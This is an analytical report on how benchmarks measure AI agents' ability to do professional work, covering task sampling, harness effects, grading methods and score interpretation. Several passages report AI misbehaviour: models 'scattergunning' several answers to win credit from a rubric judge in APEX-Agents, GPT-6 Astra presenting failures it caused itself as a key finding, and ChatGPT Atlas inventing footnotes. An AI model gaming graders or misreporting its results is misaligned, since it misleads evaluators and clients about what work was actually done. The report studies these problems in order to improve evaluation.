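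The professionals had 14 years of experience on average. They based each task on work they had produced. For each task, they wrote a request, often with reference files, and supplied the finished product. Each task then went through at least three human reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that a task takes an expert seven hours on average. Their appendix gives a mean of 8.63 hours for the full set, but a median of four. The longest task takes 605 hours, or about 15 working weeks, and a few tasks of that size raise the mean considerably. The task writers estimated these times, and other experts checked them.

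GDPval leaves out physical work, communication between people, proprietary software and tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. It also gives the agent full instructions at the start, whereas in most offices part of the work is finding out what the boss wants and where the figures are. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

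Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past freelance work for *Remote Labor Index* instead of asking for new tasks. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, advertised on the freelance marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 per project for the original brief, the input files and the finished product. They received 550 projects from 358 freelancers, then discarded most of them and added a few dozen from other sources to reach a final set of 240. The original work took 28.9 hours per project on average, with a median of 11.5, and cost a median of $200.

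These projects are fairly realistic, because in most cases somebody paid for the work. But they are not a representative sample of work on Upwork, let alone of remote work in general. Mazeika and colleagues excluded 21 of Upwork's 64 categories before they began, and the final set covers 23. They left out physical work, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also dropped projects that required human interaction and work that is hard to inspect in a web browser, such as the programming behind a website (back-end development). Brand and Burnham point out that the set leans towards multimedia work because a judge must be able to see or hear the result.

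Relying on freelancers to sell past projects also filters the tasks, though less visibly. Freelancers could sell only work they were free to share, so confidential projects are presumably rare. Those who could choose which project to sell are also unlikely to have sent one that ended in a dispute with the client.

For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had experts act out whole projects. Mercor, the company behind the test, runs a marketplace for professional talent. It first surveyed 227 finance professionals, management consultants and lawyers about how they spend their time. It then put experts into teams, with roles such as partner and analyst. Each team worked on an invented project for five to ten days, with one expert playing the customer. The teams sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides.

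The result was 33 "worlds", each with 166 files on average. The experts then wrote 480 tasks for agents to carry out in these worlds, 160 for each profession. Many of the files are irrelevant to a given task. In one case that Brand and Burnham describe, the agent has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, but the folder also holds papers for another client and material on privacy laws from outside Europe. A GDPval task, by contrast, comes only with files that the agent needs, so the agent doesn't have to work out which ones are relevant.

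The experts estimated that the tasks would take 1.82 hours on average. Vidgen and colleagues checked this by having other experts do 96 of them, which took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70 for those 96. (They report an overestimate of 33%, but that comes from comparing the measured time with the estimate for all 480 tasks. For the tasks that people actually timed, it is 24%.)

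APEX-Agents also leaves out much of the working day. People in the survey spent 47% of their time on core professional activities and 28% on meetings and other communication. The agent cannot ask a colleague anything, and it has no web search. Even within the core activities, the mix of tasks differs from the job. Consultants said they spend 15% of their core time preparing and giving presentations, and bankers 12%, but only six of the 480 tasks require a presentation, while 422 require only a message in reply.

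| Test | Tasks | Source | Average human time | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 | Experts in 44 occupations write tasks from their own work | About 7 hours | Physical work, communication, proprietary software, unwritten knowledge |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | Finished projects, mostly from freelancers | 28.9 hours | Physical work, human interaction, slow results, back-end development |
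| APEX-Agents | 480 | Experts in three professions act out projects | 1.8 hours (estimated) | Meetings, conversation, web search |

Like xbench, all three tests leave out dealings with other people. Their makers used quite different methods, so the gap probably has more to do with the difficulty of putting a conversation into a fixed task than with any one method.

### Whose work should count?

Testers also disagree about which jobs to sample. GDPval selects jobs based on current economic output. That is reasonable for a government or an economist who wants to know how much existing paid work AI could affect, but current GDP and wages don't show where people will find agents worth paying for.

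SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, considers this a mistake. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from the sectors that get the highest return from the most capable models, rather than from the economy as a whole. They therefore chose 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law, quantitative trading and AI research itself, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. According to the test's website (SemiAnalysis, *GDPx*), 14 specialist partners helped make its 206 tasks.

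In a follow-up, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe that many tasks already cannot justify the price of a model such as Claude Fable 5.2. If most insurance paperwork needs only a cheap model, harder insurance tasks would reveal little about the best one. This is a good argument for a test of frontier models but a weaker one for a test of economic value, because it rests on a forecast about revenue that no GDPx score can confirm. It is also of little use to a recruitment firm, because recruitment is not among the 11 fields.

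In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) also object to choosing tasks by their economic value, because they think it treats the agent as a replacement for the worker. They would rather ask workers what they want to hand over. They used an existing survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from one to five, how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. They selected 35 occupations and wrote 130 tasks based on duties that scored above three.

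JobBench compares two tasks for reporters to show how much the choice of task can change what is tested. In the GDPval task, the agent receives a packet of sources and has to edit a story into a publishable article. But reporters most want to delegate checking facts against reference materials, so in the JobBench task the agent compares several years of water-quality data with federal guidance, verifies where pollution exceeded the limits and identifies the communities most at risk. Both tasks are part of a reporter's work, but an agent could be good at one and poor at the other.

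Pay still helped determine which occupations JobBench kept, because Li and colleagues ranked those that passed the survey threshold by a measure based on total wages. The survey also left out most duties. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) started from 18,796 O*NET entries and kept the 2,131 that a language model judged feasible on a computer and that workers do more than once a month, among other conditions. The survey therefore could not show whether workers wanted to hand over physical tasks, such as lifting in a warehouse.

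Employers would also not always pay to automate the tasks that workers want to delegate. Recruiters might be happy to hand off the paperwork after a hire, while the head of the firm cares more about finding candidates faster. Workers' preferences strongly affect whether they will welcome an agent, but they don't show how much money it would earn.

For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) aimed for breadth instead. The team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, grouped the occupations in the US federal classification by the kind of software work they involve, and excluded sectors whose main work is not digital. The test has tasks in all 55 of the resulting subfields. Experts submit completed projects that took them days or weeks. Reviewers return weak proposals for revision, engineers turn the accepted ones into working tests, and a committee of experts checks the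 result. The June 2026 paper lists 1,490 task instances, of which 323 were still waiting for quality control.

By the same classification, GDPval covers 16 of the 55 subfields and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. Sun and colleagues designed their test to fill categories they had drawn up, so it was guaranteed to cover all 55. The comparison is more informative about the other tests, though it relies on a language model's help in matching one set of categories to another. The number of instances in their test also overstates its variety, because several can share one procedure. One manufacturing procedure supplies 18 instances with different workpieces.

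Sun and colleagues require that software or a clear rubric can check every result, and one of their examples shows how this can change the job being tested. They would reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it gives a grader nothing definite to check. They prefer a task in which the agent reproduces an existing game, because a program can then compare the map and the characters with the original. That is a much better test item, but it no longer tests whether the agent can design a game.

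Test designers also use current models to choose tasks. Experts writing for APEX-Agents could try a task on leading agents and revise it to make it harder, which tilts the test towards work that agents find difficult. Li and colleagues ran several agents on each candidate task for JobBench and kept it only if the agents had, between them, met more than 90% of its scoring criteria, which excludes work that no agent can yet do. Chen and colleagues say that the difficulty of xbench should match the real job and not rise as models improve. That aim suits a workflow test better than either of the other approaches, because without it an employer can't tell whether a score of 40% reflects the difficulty of the job or the way the tasks were selected.

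The best sampling rule depends on the purpose. GDPval's rule suits questions about the present economy, GDPx's suits a comparison of the most expensive models, and JobBench's suits a company that wants its staff to like the result. A recruitment firm would do best to sample its own vacancies, in proportion to the time each kind of work takes.

### Mapping the tests onto American jobs

If every team samples differently, their tests might at least cover most kinds of work between them. In March 2026, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford checked this in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They compared 43 agent benchmarks, with a total of 72,342 tasks, with the 1,016 occupations in the US labour market.

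They used O*NET to classify work by domain and by skill. Domains are fields such as law or management, with 23 job families at the top level. Skills are activities that occur in many jobs, such as getting information or resolving conflicts, with 41 at the most detailed level. They then had a language model assign each task to every domain and skill it involved. To save money, they took tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added almost nothing, which left 10,288 tasks. Two people checked a sample of 90, and their agreement with the model was about 91% for domains and 89% for skills.

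Coverage is the share of categories that at least one task reaches. Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 domains, or job families (56.5%), and 35 of the 41 skills, or activities (85.4%). GDPval had the highest coverage of any single benchmark, with 47.8% of domains and 58.5% of skills. The Remote Labor Index covered 21.7% of domains and 17.1% of skills, but those figures come from nine public projects and are weak evidence about the full set of 240.

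This measure is generous, since a single task is enough to count a whole category as covered. Agent benchmarks concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and law for 0.3%, even though Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The skills the benchmarks test most are getting information and working with computers. They rarely test interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs.

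Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to testers favouring work that is easy to specify and check. The makers of xbench gave much the same reason for leaving out interviews and negotiation. The gap in the recruitment test is therefore typical of agent testing in general.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the percentages. First, programming is useful in many occupations, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a coding test can be relevant to an accountant or a biologist. Second, a language model assigned the label "digital" to written descriptions of duties. A manager may approve a budget on a computer, but the decision may depend on conversations held in person. Even if someone wrote the tests, an agent could not necessarily do 88% of a manager's work.

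The 43 benchmarks do not include the newer tests APEX-Agents (which has 160 law tasks), xbench, JobBench and Agents' Last Exam. These probably narrow the gap in law and business. They do much less to narrow the gap in interaction with other people, because the agent still works alone on a request that somebody else has written.

### How tasks age

A task based on real work can go out of date. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham tried the links in the 220 public GDPval tasks and found two tasks with sources that no longer opened. They expected that number to grow because more than half of GDPval's tasks involve research and depend on the live web. The check also understates the problem, because a link may still work after the information has disappeared from the page.

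They also found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, written as if that period had not yet begun. The original expert had to forecast, but an agent attempting the task today can look up what happened, so the task now tests search instead of judgement. Scores can therefore fall because of dead links or rise because of hindsight, even if the agent itself has not changed.

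Recruitment tasks go out of date particularly fast because people change jobs. Suppose the reference answer for a general manager's vacancy names two people, and one of them retires. An agent that finds the news and leaves him out would wrongly lose marks. Chen and colleagues observe that the pool of influencers also changes, as some suddenly become famous and others stop posting. They therefore label each xbench task as static or dynamic, and continue to collect dynamic tasks from current business. The new tasks keep the test close to the job but make scores harder to compare between rounds.

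Vidgen and colleagues did the opposite in APEX-Agents. They turned web search off and put everything an agent needs into the files, so the tasks will be the same in five years. The disadvantage is that lawyers doing research normally look beyond the files they already have. Lawyers in the team's survey spent a quarter of their core time on research, and legal research is the most common type of task in the law section.

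Sun and colleagues have released only 150 of their 1,490 task instances and plan to move private ones into the public set over time to replace those they retire. This is a good defence against contamination, but a private question about last year's market goes out of date as quickly as a public one. Someone still has to reread old tasks and check whether a professional would recognise them as current work.

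The job itself also changes. Chen and colleagues expect that once agents become commercially useful in a field, people will spend more time on work that is hard to evaluate. Recruiters, for example, would search less and interview, advise and negotiate more. A test built from a headhunter's week in 2025 would then cover less of the job as agents got better at the tasks in the test.

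## Running the agent and grading its work

Evaluators decide which tools the agent gets, how long it may work and who grades the result. These decisions can change the score even when the model and the task stay the same.

### The harness

Sun and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in five harnesses on the 152 public tasks of Agents' Last Exam. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24.0% of the tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and 19.1% in Droid, made by another company, a difference of about seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20.4% in Cursor but only 13.2% in Claude Code, although Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code. Among well-built harnesses, the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice of harness. The harness can still reverse a close ranking, as when GPT-5.5 in Droid finished behind Opus 4.7 in Cursor.

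Some testers therefore put every model in the same harness. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes a test of legal work in which every model runs in Claude Code, whereas the test's creators had used different harnesses for different models. This compares the models more cleanly, but it may favour models better suited to that harness. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each model instead runs in the strongest harness available for its family. Customers learn more about the products on sale this way, but less about why one beats another.

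A poor harness leads to under-elicitation, where a test measures less than a model can do because the harness, tools or time limit held it back. Patwardhan and colleagues found an example while running GDPval. GPT-5 was submitting badly formatted files, although it was already able to check and correct them. They instructed it to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting. The share of runs in which it inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate against human professionals rose by five percentage points.

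### One hour for a 29-hour project

Brand and Burnham suspected something similar in the first results from the Remote Labor Index. The testers' own harnesses gave agents one hour for projects that had taken freelancers about 29 hours on average. Agents work faster than people, but a long animation takes as long to render for an agent as for a person.

The agents also lacked much of the software that a freelancer would use. One harness let them control a Linux desktop, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run, so they used free alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD. The other harness worked through typed commands and steered agents towards a few built-in tools, including Google's Veo for video. When agents used Veo, its faults, such as garbled text, appeared in their work. Mazeika and colleagues tried GPT-5 in both harnesses, and it automated 1.7% of projects (four) with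 typed commands and 0.8% (two) with the desktop. A deliverable cost $2.34 on average and no run reached the $30 limit, so the budget did not constrain the agents.

The testers have since improved the conditions twice.

| Round | Time limit | Other conditions | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One hour by default | Little relevant software installed | 2.5% (Manus, in its own harness) |
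| First upgrade | Considerably longer | More software installed | 3.75% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| July 2026 | 24 hours | Over 30 professional applications, a graphics processor, a critic, larger budgets | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The first upgrade made little visible difference. Opus 4.5 scores 3.75% on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, or nine projects, compared with six for the earlier leader. Either the hour had not been the main obstacle, or the new conditions were still limiting the model.

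For the July 2026 round, the Center for AI Safety added a critic, a second agent that opened the files and checked them against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%.

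The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came with newer models as well as better conditions, so the conditions cannot be credited with all of it. Running Opus 4.5 again under the July conditions would help separate the two effects. The July results suggest that the model matters a great deal, because Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in much the same set-up, though with a larger budget.

(Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all of the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%.)

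### Seventy-nine tools

In APEX-Agents, the suspected problem was too many tools. Brand and Burnham counted 79, for jobs as small as editing a document's footer, while Vidgen and colleagues count 63 in the standard set-up. The agent started with only a few tools for finding other tools, and had to look up each one it wanted and add it to its "toolbelt".

Many of these tools only wrapped well-known Python libraries in new commands. Brand and Burnham suspected that models would do better in a coding harness such as Claude Code, where they could directly use the libraries they already knew. The usage figures in Vidgen and colleagues lend this some support. Across 30,720 runs, agents added a tool about 200,000 times and inspected one about 78,000 times, so roughly a fifth of their tool calls went to managing tools rather than doing the banker's or lawyer's work. This may not have lowered their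 scores, because an agent can waste calls and still finish. To find out, the same models would have to be run in a simpler harness.

Mercor revised the test in September 2026. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report searching 26,302 runs for software packages that models had tried to use and installing every package that appeared at least 25 times. The new harness allows 100 turns and three hours per task, while the old one allowed 250 steps. Mercor (2026) warns that changing the number of steps may make results incomparable with the leaderboard.

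Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score on the revised test, at 68.6%. But Mercor had also rewritten tasks, cut their number from 480 to 240 and replaced the judge. Bennett and colleagues say that the clearer tasks raised scores overall. It remains unknown how much the old tools had held models back.

### Web access and missing context

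An agent may be unable to attempt a task without the right web access. Chen and colleagues tested agents through the websites of the companies that made them, each with its own search. They left DeepSeek R1 out of the marketing results because it could not reach YouTube and other necessary sources. A score of zero would have been accurate for the product's use in finding influencers, but misleading as a measure of the model.

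Internet access can also make a task too easy. Some of the human deliverables in the Remote Labor Index are online, so Mazeika and colleagues block those sites. Brand and Burnham point out that an archive or another site may still have a copy.

Testers must also decide how much to tell the agent. In the revised APEX-Agents, the request often leaves out a detail, such as a firm's usual way of calculating a figure, that can be found in the project's emails or documents. The general instructions tell agents that such information may be there. Bennett and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's communications in 93.1% of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. When those two did search, their scores improved markedly.

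An analyst has to find out how the firm likes its figures, so an agent that does not look has failed at part of the job. An agent without design software, by contrast, is working under a handicap that the job does not impose, because a freelance designer would have that software.

### Programmed checks

The most consistent way to grade the result is with a program. In Agents' Last Exam, the agent works on a virtual machine and saves its files to an output folder. The reference answer is in another folder that the agent cannot see. When the agent stops, a program written for that task compares the agent's files with the reference answer and gives a score between zero and one.

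Most of these programs use a method that Sun and colleagues call gate-and-score. For example, if the agent has written instructions for a cutting machine, the program can first check whether the tool would collide with anything. If it would, the agent scores zero, however good the rest of the work is. Otherwise, the program measures how closely the finished surface matches the intended one. Other tasks require exact values or figures within a set tolerance. Where appearance matters, as in a video clip, a language model answers narrow yes-or-no questions and the program adds up the answers.

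The same check can work on records instead of files. *AutomationBench*, as *ShellBench* (2026) describes it, has 600 business workflows in 47 simulated applications and checks the state of the records at the end. That would be a good way to tell whether an agent had moved a candidate to the interview stage, but not whether its email to the candidate was tactful.

A grading program checks only what its author thought of. It may reject good work that differs from the reference if its tolerance is too narrow, or accept bad work if the tolerance is too wide. Sun and colleagues have experts review the tolerances for both faults. Hiding the checks also helps, because the agent cannot then tailor its work to them. METR (2025) hid the tests from coding agents partly for this reason, but also had people judge whether each piece of code was fit to merge, since hidden tests can be just as incomplete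 as visible ones.

### Rubrics and LLM judges

APEX-Agents, by Vidgen and colleagues, uses rubrics because a legal memo can be right in many different wordings. For each task, an expert writes between one and ten criteria, each a short statement that is either true or false of the agent's work. The criteria cover only essentials and average about four per task. MKA, another test of professional work in the *ShellBench* survey, has much longer rubrics, with 14,284 weighted criteria for 200 tasks, or about 71 each.

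In the original version, a language model first picked out the item to grade, such as the agent's message or an edited spreadsheet. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then graded it against one criterion at a time. Along with the criterion, the judge received the request, the agent's output and a log of what the agent had changed, but not the steps the agent had taken. It marked each criterion "met" or "not met" and gave a short reason.

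Vidgen and colleagues compared the judge with experts on 747 such decisions, and it agreed on 98.5% of them. It wrongly passed seven and wrongly failed four. This impressive result owes a lot to the criteria, because checking whether a memo names the right deadline is much easier than judging whether the memo is good.

Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, was also one of the models tested. It came first with 24.0%, one point ahead of GPT-5.2, a lead that was not statistically significant. In the comparison with experts, it wrongly passed only one of 84 criteria on its own work, about the same rate as for other models. But with so few cases, the check could easily miss a bias large enough to produce a one-point lead.

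### Answers that covered every possibility

A more serious weakness became apparent in July 2026. The judge checked whether the right information was present, and some models had begun to give several answers to tasks that had only one. For example, if a criterion requires a company valuation of $410 million, an agent might reply that the value is $410 million using the median of comparable firms, or $455 million using the mean. The judge marks the criterion as met because the right figure is there, but a banker who sent this reply to a client would be leaving the client to do the hard part, which is choosing between the figures.

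Bennett and colleagues call this "scattergunning". They removed or withheld the scores of models that did it, then revised the test. Hedging is reasonable when a request is ambiguous, so experts first audited the tasks three times to make sure each had a single correct answer that the agent could find in the files. The researchers now instruct agents to commit to one answer and warn them that a scattergun answer earns no credit.

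The new judge is a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. To teach it to tell a hedge from a harmless note in brackets, Bennett and colleagues hand-labelled 1,407 rubric items from 337 runs. They then improved its instructions, without changing the model, using GEPA, a method that automatically rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best. On 354 labelled items held back for testing, the new judge was much better at catching scattergunning, and more accurate than the average of three human graders working independently. When it finds scattergunning, it gives zero for the affected criterion only.

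Some older models lost more than 20% under the new judge, even though the instructions had warned them. Most of the newest models lost nothing.

The stricter judge also wrongly fails 8.0% of correct items, up from 5.3% with the plain prompt. The revised rubrics still have about four criteria each, according to Mercor, and an agent has to meet them all. If the errors were independent, a perfect answer to a four-criterion task would pass only 72% of the time, and four perfect answers in a row would all pass only 26% of the time. But GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3% of the tasks in all four of its runs, so the errors probably fall on the same few criteria each time, or are less common in ordinary runs than in the labelled sample. Either way, some of the remaining failures on the leaderboard are likely to be the judge's errors.

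### Comparison with a professional's work

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues used expert comparisons instead of a fixed list of criteria. An expert in the occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional, then ranks the work and explains the ranking. The headline figure is how often the model's work wins, sometimes with ties included. This method lets experts consider qualities that are hard to write into a rubric, such as whether a slide looks professional.

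Human grading takes a lot of time. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks and had three people grade every result. Each model therefore required 1,980 comparisons at more than an hour each, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person.

The comparison is not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. An expert who recognised a model's style could have favoured its work or marked it down. Experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a single verdict on one task is weak evidence of quality.

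Work that loses the comparison can still be useful. When other experts looked at the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but not as good as the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse. A win doesn't guarantee that the work is good enough to use, because the human's work might not have been good enough either.

The Remote Labor Index deals with this by judging the work by whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Instead, three graders compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it is worse, as good or better. The comparison is not blind, because graders need to know which version is the freelancer's to see what standard the job required, minor flaws included.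 But graders who know that a machine made the other version may look harder for its faults, and their training includes a list of common AI mistakes.

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time. Agreement would be high even with random grading because almost every project failed, and two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. The team provides better evidence by re-examining every pass and 50 randomly chosen comparisons, which turned up no case in which graders had wrongly preferred the human's work. They expect agreement to fall as agents improve and their mistakes become harder to spot.

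Grading took 11.4 minutes on average, which is quick for such large projects, because most of the failures were obvious. Automating it would still be convenient. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened both deliverables in the proper applications, and adjusted it until it passed about as many of the older models' projects as people had. When tested on newer models, the judge ranked them in largely the right order, but its acceptance rates were far too high. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 6.25% and 8.33%.

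An LLM judge that cannot do a piece of professional work may not be able to tell when another agent has not done it. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, together with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. To notice the mismatch, a grader has to open the model in design software and look around, which is the kind of work that agents are still bad at.

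### A mark from one to five

xbench's recruitment test uses a simpler scale. An LLM judge compares the agent's answer with the headhunter's, writes an analysis and then gives a mark from one to five. Chen and colleagues describe a five as accurate and free of invented facts, and a one as completely wrong and containing inventions. They convert the marks to a scale from 0 to 100, so that a three becomes 50.

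Middle scores are hard to interpret. An agent that finds one of two suitable general managers might get a three, and so might an agent that finds both but invents part of one candidate's career. The first answer is incomplete but safe to use, while the second could embarrass the firm in front of its client. Averages are even harder to interpret, since a 50 can come from middling answers or from an even mix of perfect and useless ones.

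The scale may also reward long lists. In company mapping, the judge matches the agent's list against the headhunter's and checks for invented names. A real but unsuitable company does not count as invented, so an agent might score higher by naming every employer in the industry. Chen and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the models being tested. It scored 60.6 in recruitment, ahead of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 57.3. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two models' similar results show that size does not guarantee an advantage. They also warn that the judge may have overrated itself, which would make the comparison weak evidence about size. They had not yet reported how well the judge agreed with people, or whether another judge would have given the same scores.

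The choice of grading model matters more when grading leaves more room for opinion. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader for GDPval from GPT-5, and it agreed with experts less often when it graded capable OpenAI models. In HyperBrowseComp, the choice of judge hardly mattered because the answers were so short.

### Average score and acceptance

Suppose a recruitment firm scores ten of an agent's shortlists against a rubric with ten criteria. Every shortlist meets eight of them, such as being the right length, arriving on time and covering the right cities. But every shortlist fails the other two, including the one essential criterion, that the candidates' job histories are true. Although the agent's average score is 80%, the firm cannot send any of the shortlists to a client.

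A second agent produces eight perfect shortlists and two blank pages. Its average is also 80%, but the firm can use the eight shortlists and easily spot the two blank pages.

The difference is large in practice. On the original APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash met an average of 39.5% of the criteria per task but met all of them in only 24.0% of its runs. The choice of measure can also change which setup scores higher. On the easiest group of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 had a higher average score in Sun and colleagues' own harness than in Codex (67.4% against 64.7%) but fully completed fewer tasks (32.8% against 38.1%). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a score of 65% for the best models on Epoch AI's own work, but this is also an average, so it does not mean that 65% of the work was usable.

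Partial credit shows developers progress that a count of passes would miss. On the hardest group of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in Codex completed none but had an average score of 11.2%, while the older GPT-5.4 scored 0.0% on both measures. Vidgen and colleagues add that partial credit is more useful for training, because it rewards a model for getting closer. Mazeika and colleagues had the same problem with counting passes when the best agent passed only six projects. They solved it by having graders compare agents with one another, since one failed attempt can come closer to an acceptable result than another. A draft that is 80% right may also save time if a person is going to finish the work anyway.

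The case for pass-or-fail grading is that clients do not accept 80% of a contract review. A valuation that uses the wrong company's earnings is wrong, however well the agent laid out the spreadsheet. Mercor has changed its primary measure over time. Vidgen and colleagues ranked agents by full passes. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* names the average score as the leaderboard's primary measure, but Mercor returned to full passes in version 1.1.

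Pass-or-fail grading is fair if the experts who write the rubric include only essentials, as Vidgen and colleagues did, because an agent that misses one has not done the task. If the rubric also covers polish, the same rule would reject work that a client would happily accept. Most of this problem can be solved with a gate, which fails any work that misses an essential and gives partial credit for the rest only to work that passes. A recruitment firm's gate could require true job histories and candidates who meet the client's stated conditions, while the layout and the wording of the summaries would affect only the score.

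## How well capability scores predict professional work

Suppose an agent answers 95% of a set of hard web-search questions correctly, and a recruitment firm wants to know whether the agent can find candidates. The test contains no vacancies or clients, so the firm has to infer how well the agent would do at recruitment from its score on web search.

### What a score lets one claim

*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers report the work activity a test represents, the setting in which the agent worked, and the product the grader scored. Together, these determine the strongest claim the score can support.

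A work activity is a kind of work that recurs across many occupations, such as inspection or advising. Hua and colleagues chose this level because the usual labels are too broad or too narrow. "Law" covers many activities, and a test may include only a few of them, while "retrieval" is only a component of an activity. To give testers a vocabulary, they sorted 12,464 task descriptions from the O*NET database into 18 activities. In these terms, a headhunter investigates people's careers, appraises candidates against a standard, advises clients and represents them in conversations with candidates. A search test alone doesn't measure any of these. Hua and colleagues would accept a retrieval score as evidence about an activity such as investigation only if the test also covered how the agent selected, compared and interpreted what it found and used it in the finished work.

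The setting includes the agent's materials and tools, what it may decide for itself, and the stage the work has reached. Each simplification of the setting narrows the claim that the score can support. If the tester hands over the right files, for example, the score is little evidence of whether the agent could have found them.

The product is everything the next person needs to continue the work. A headhunter who receives a shortlist needs the candidates' names, links for checking each job history, and a note of what the agent assumed where the client's wording was vague.

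Hua and colleagues apply this to one task from each of three tests. In a GDPval task, the agent plays a federal grants manager and builds a tool for assessing how risky an applicant is. They classify the task as mainly inspection and design. A good result shows that the agent can build such a tool to a fixed brief, but not that it can administer grants, because nobody uses the tool in a grant review. One question in OfficeQA Pro, a test about old US Treasury bulletins, requires defence-spending figures from 1940 and 1953 and an adjustment for inflation. The grader checks only the final number, whereas an analyst's manager would also want to see the sources and the formula. In a task from APEX-SWE, a software-engineering test, the agent writes a script that uploads a file to a simulated cloud store. The grader checks that the script runs and the file arrives. This is better evidence than a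 written answer, but the task doesn't cover who should have access to the file or how to reverse the upload.

These rules for reporting are sensible, but they concern what a test represents, and a test can predict work it doesn't represent. If web search and headhunting depend on the same general ability, search scores will predict headhunting performance well even though the search test involves no clients. To find out whether they do, someone has to give the same models both kinds of test.

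### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI is well placed to compare capability scores with professional work, since it runs a capability index and can give its own staff's work to agents. For *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho chose three tasks from work there, mostly his own, and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get agents to do each one.

One task was to rebuild the web page for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. Claude Code produced a working page, but many of its predictions were far from the original's and some features were missing. In another task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. He gave it about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback, but still concluded that he would rather rewrite the article from scratch.

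The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours of tedious work. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text and ended up reading the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text to one of the sites but made up the footnotes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had by then matched industry experts on GDPval. Ho chose tasks that he expected agents to find difficult, so their failure on all three is weak evidence about the rest of his job. It does show that parity on GDPval doesn't rule out failure at fairly ordinary office work.

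Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger test in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

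Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would use to judge an employee. On the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166. Hong and colleagues say that a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over. They also say Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

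The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of other models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In the design task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a cluttered graph, while a staff designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

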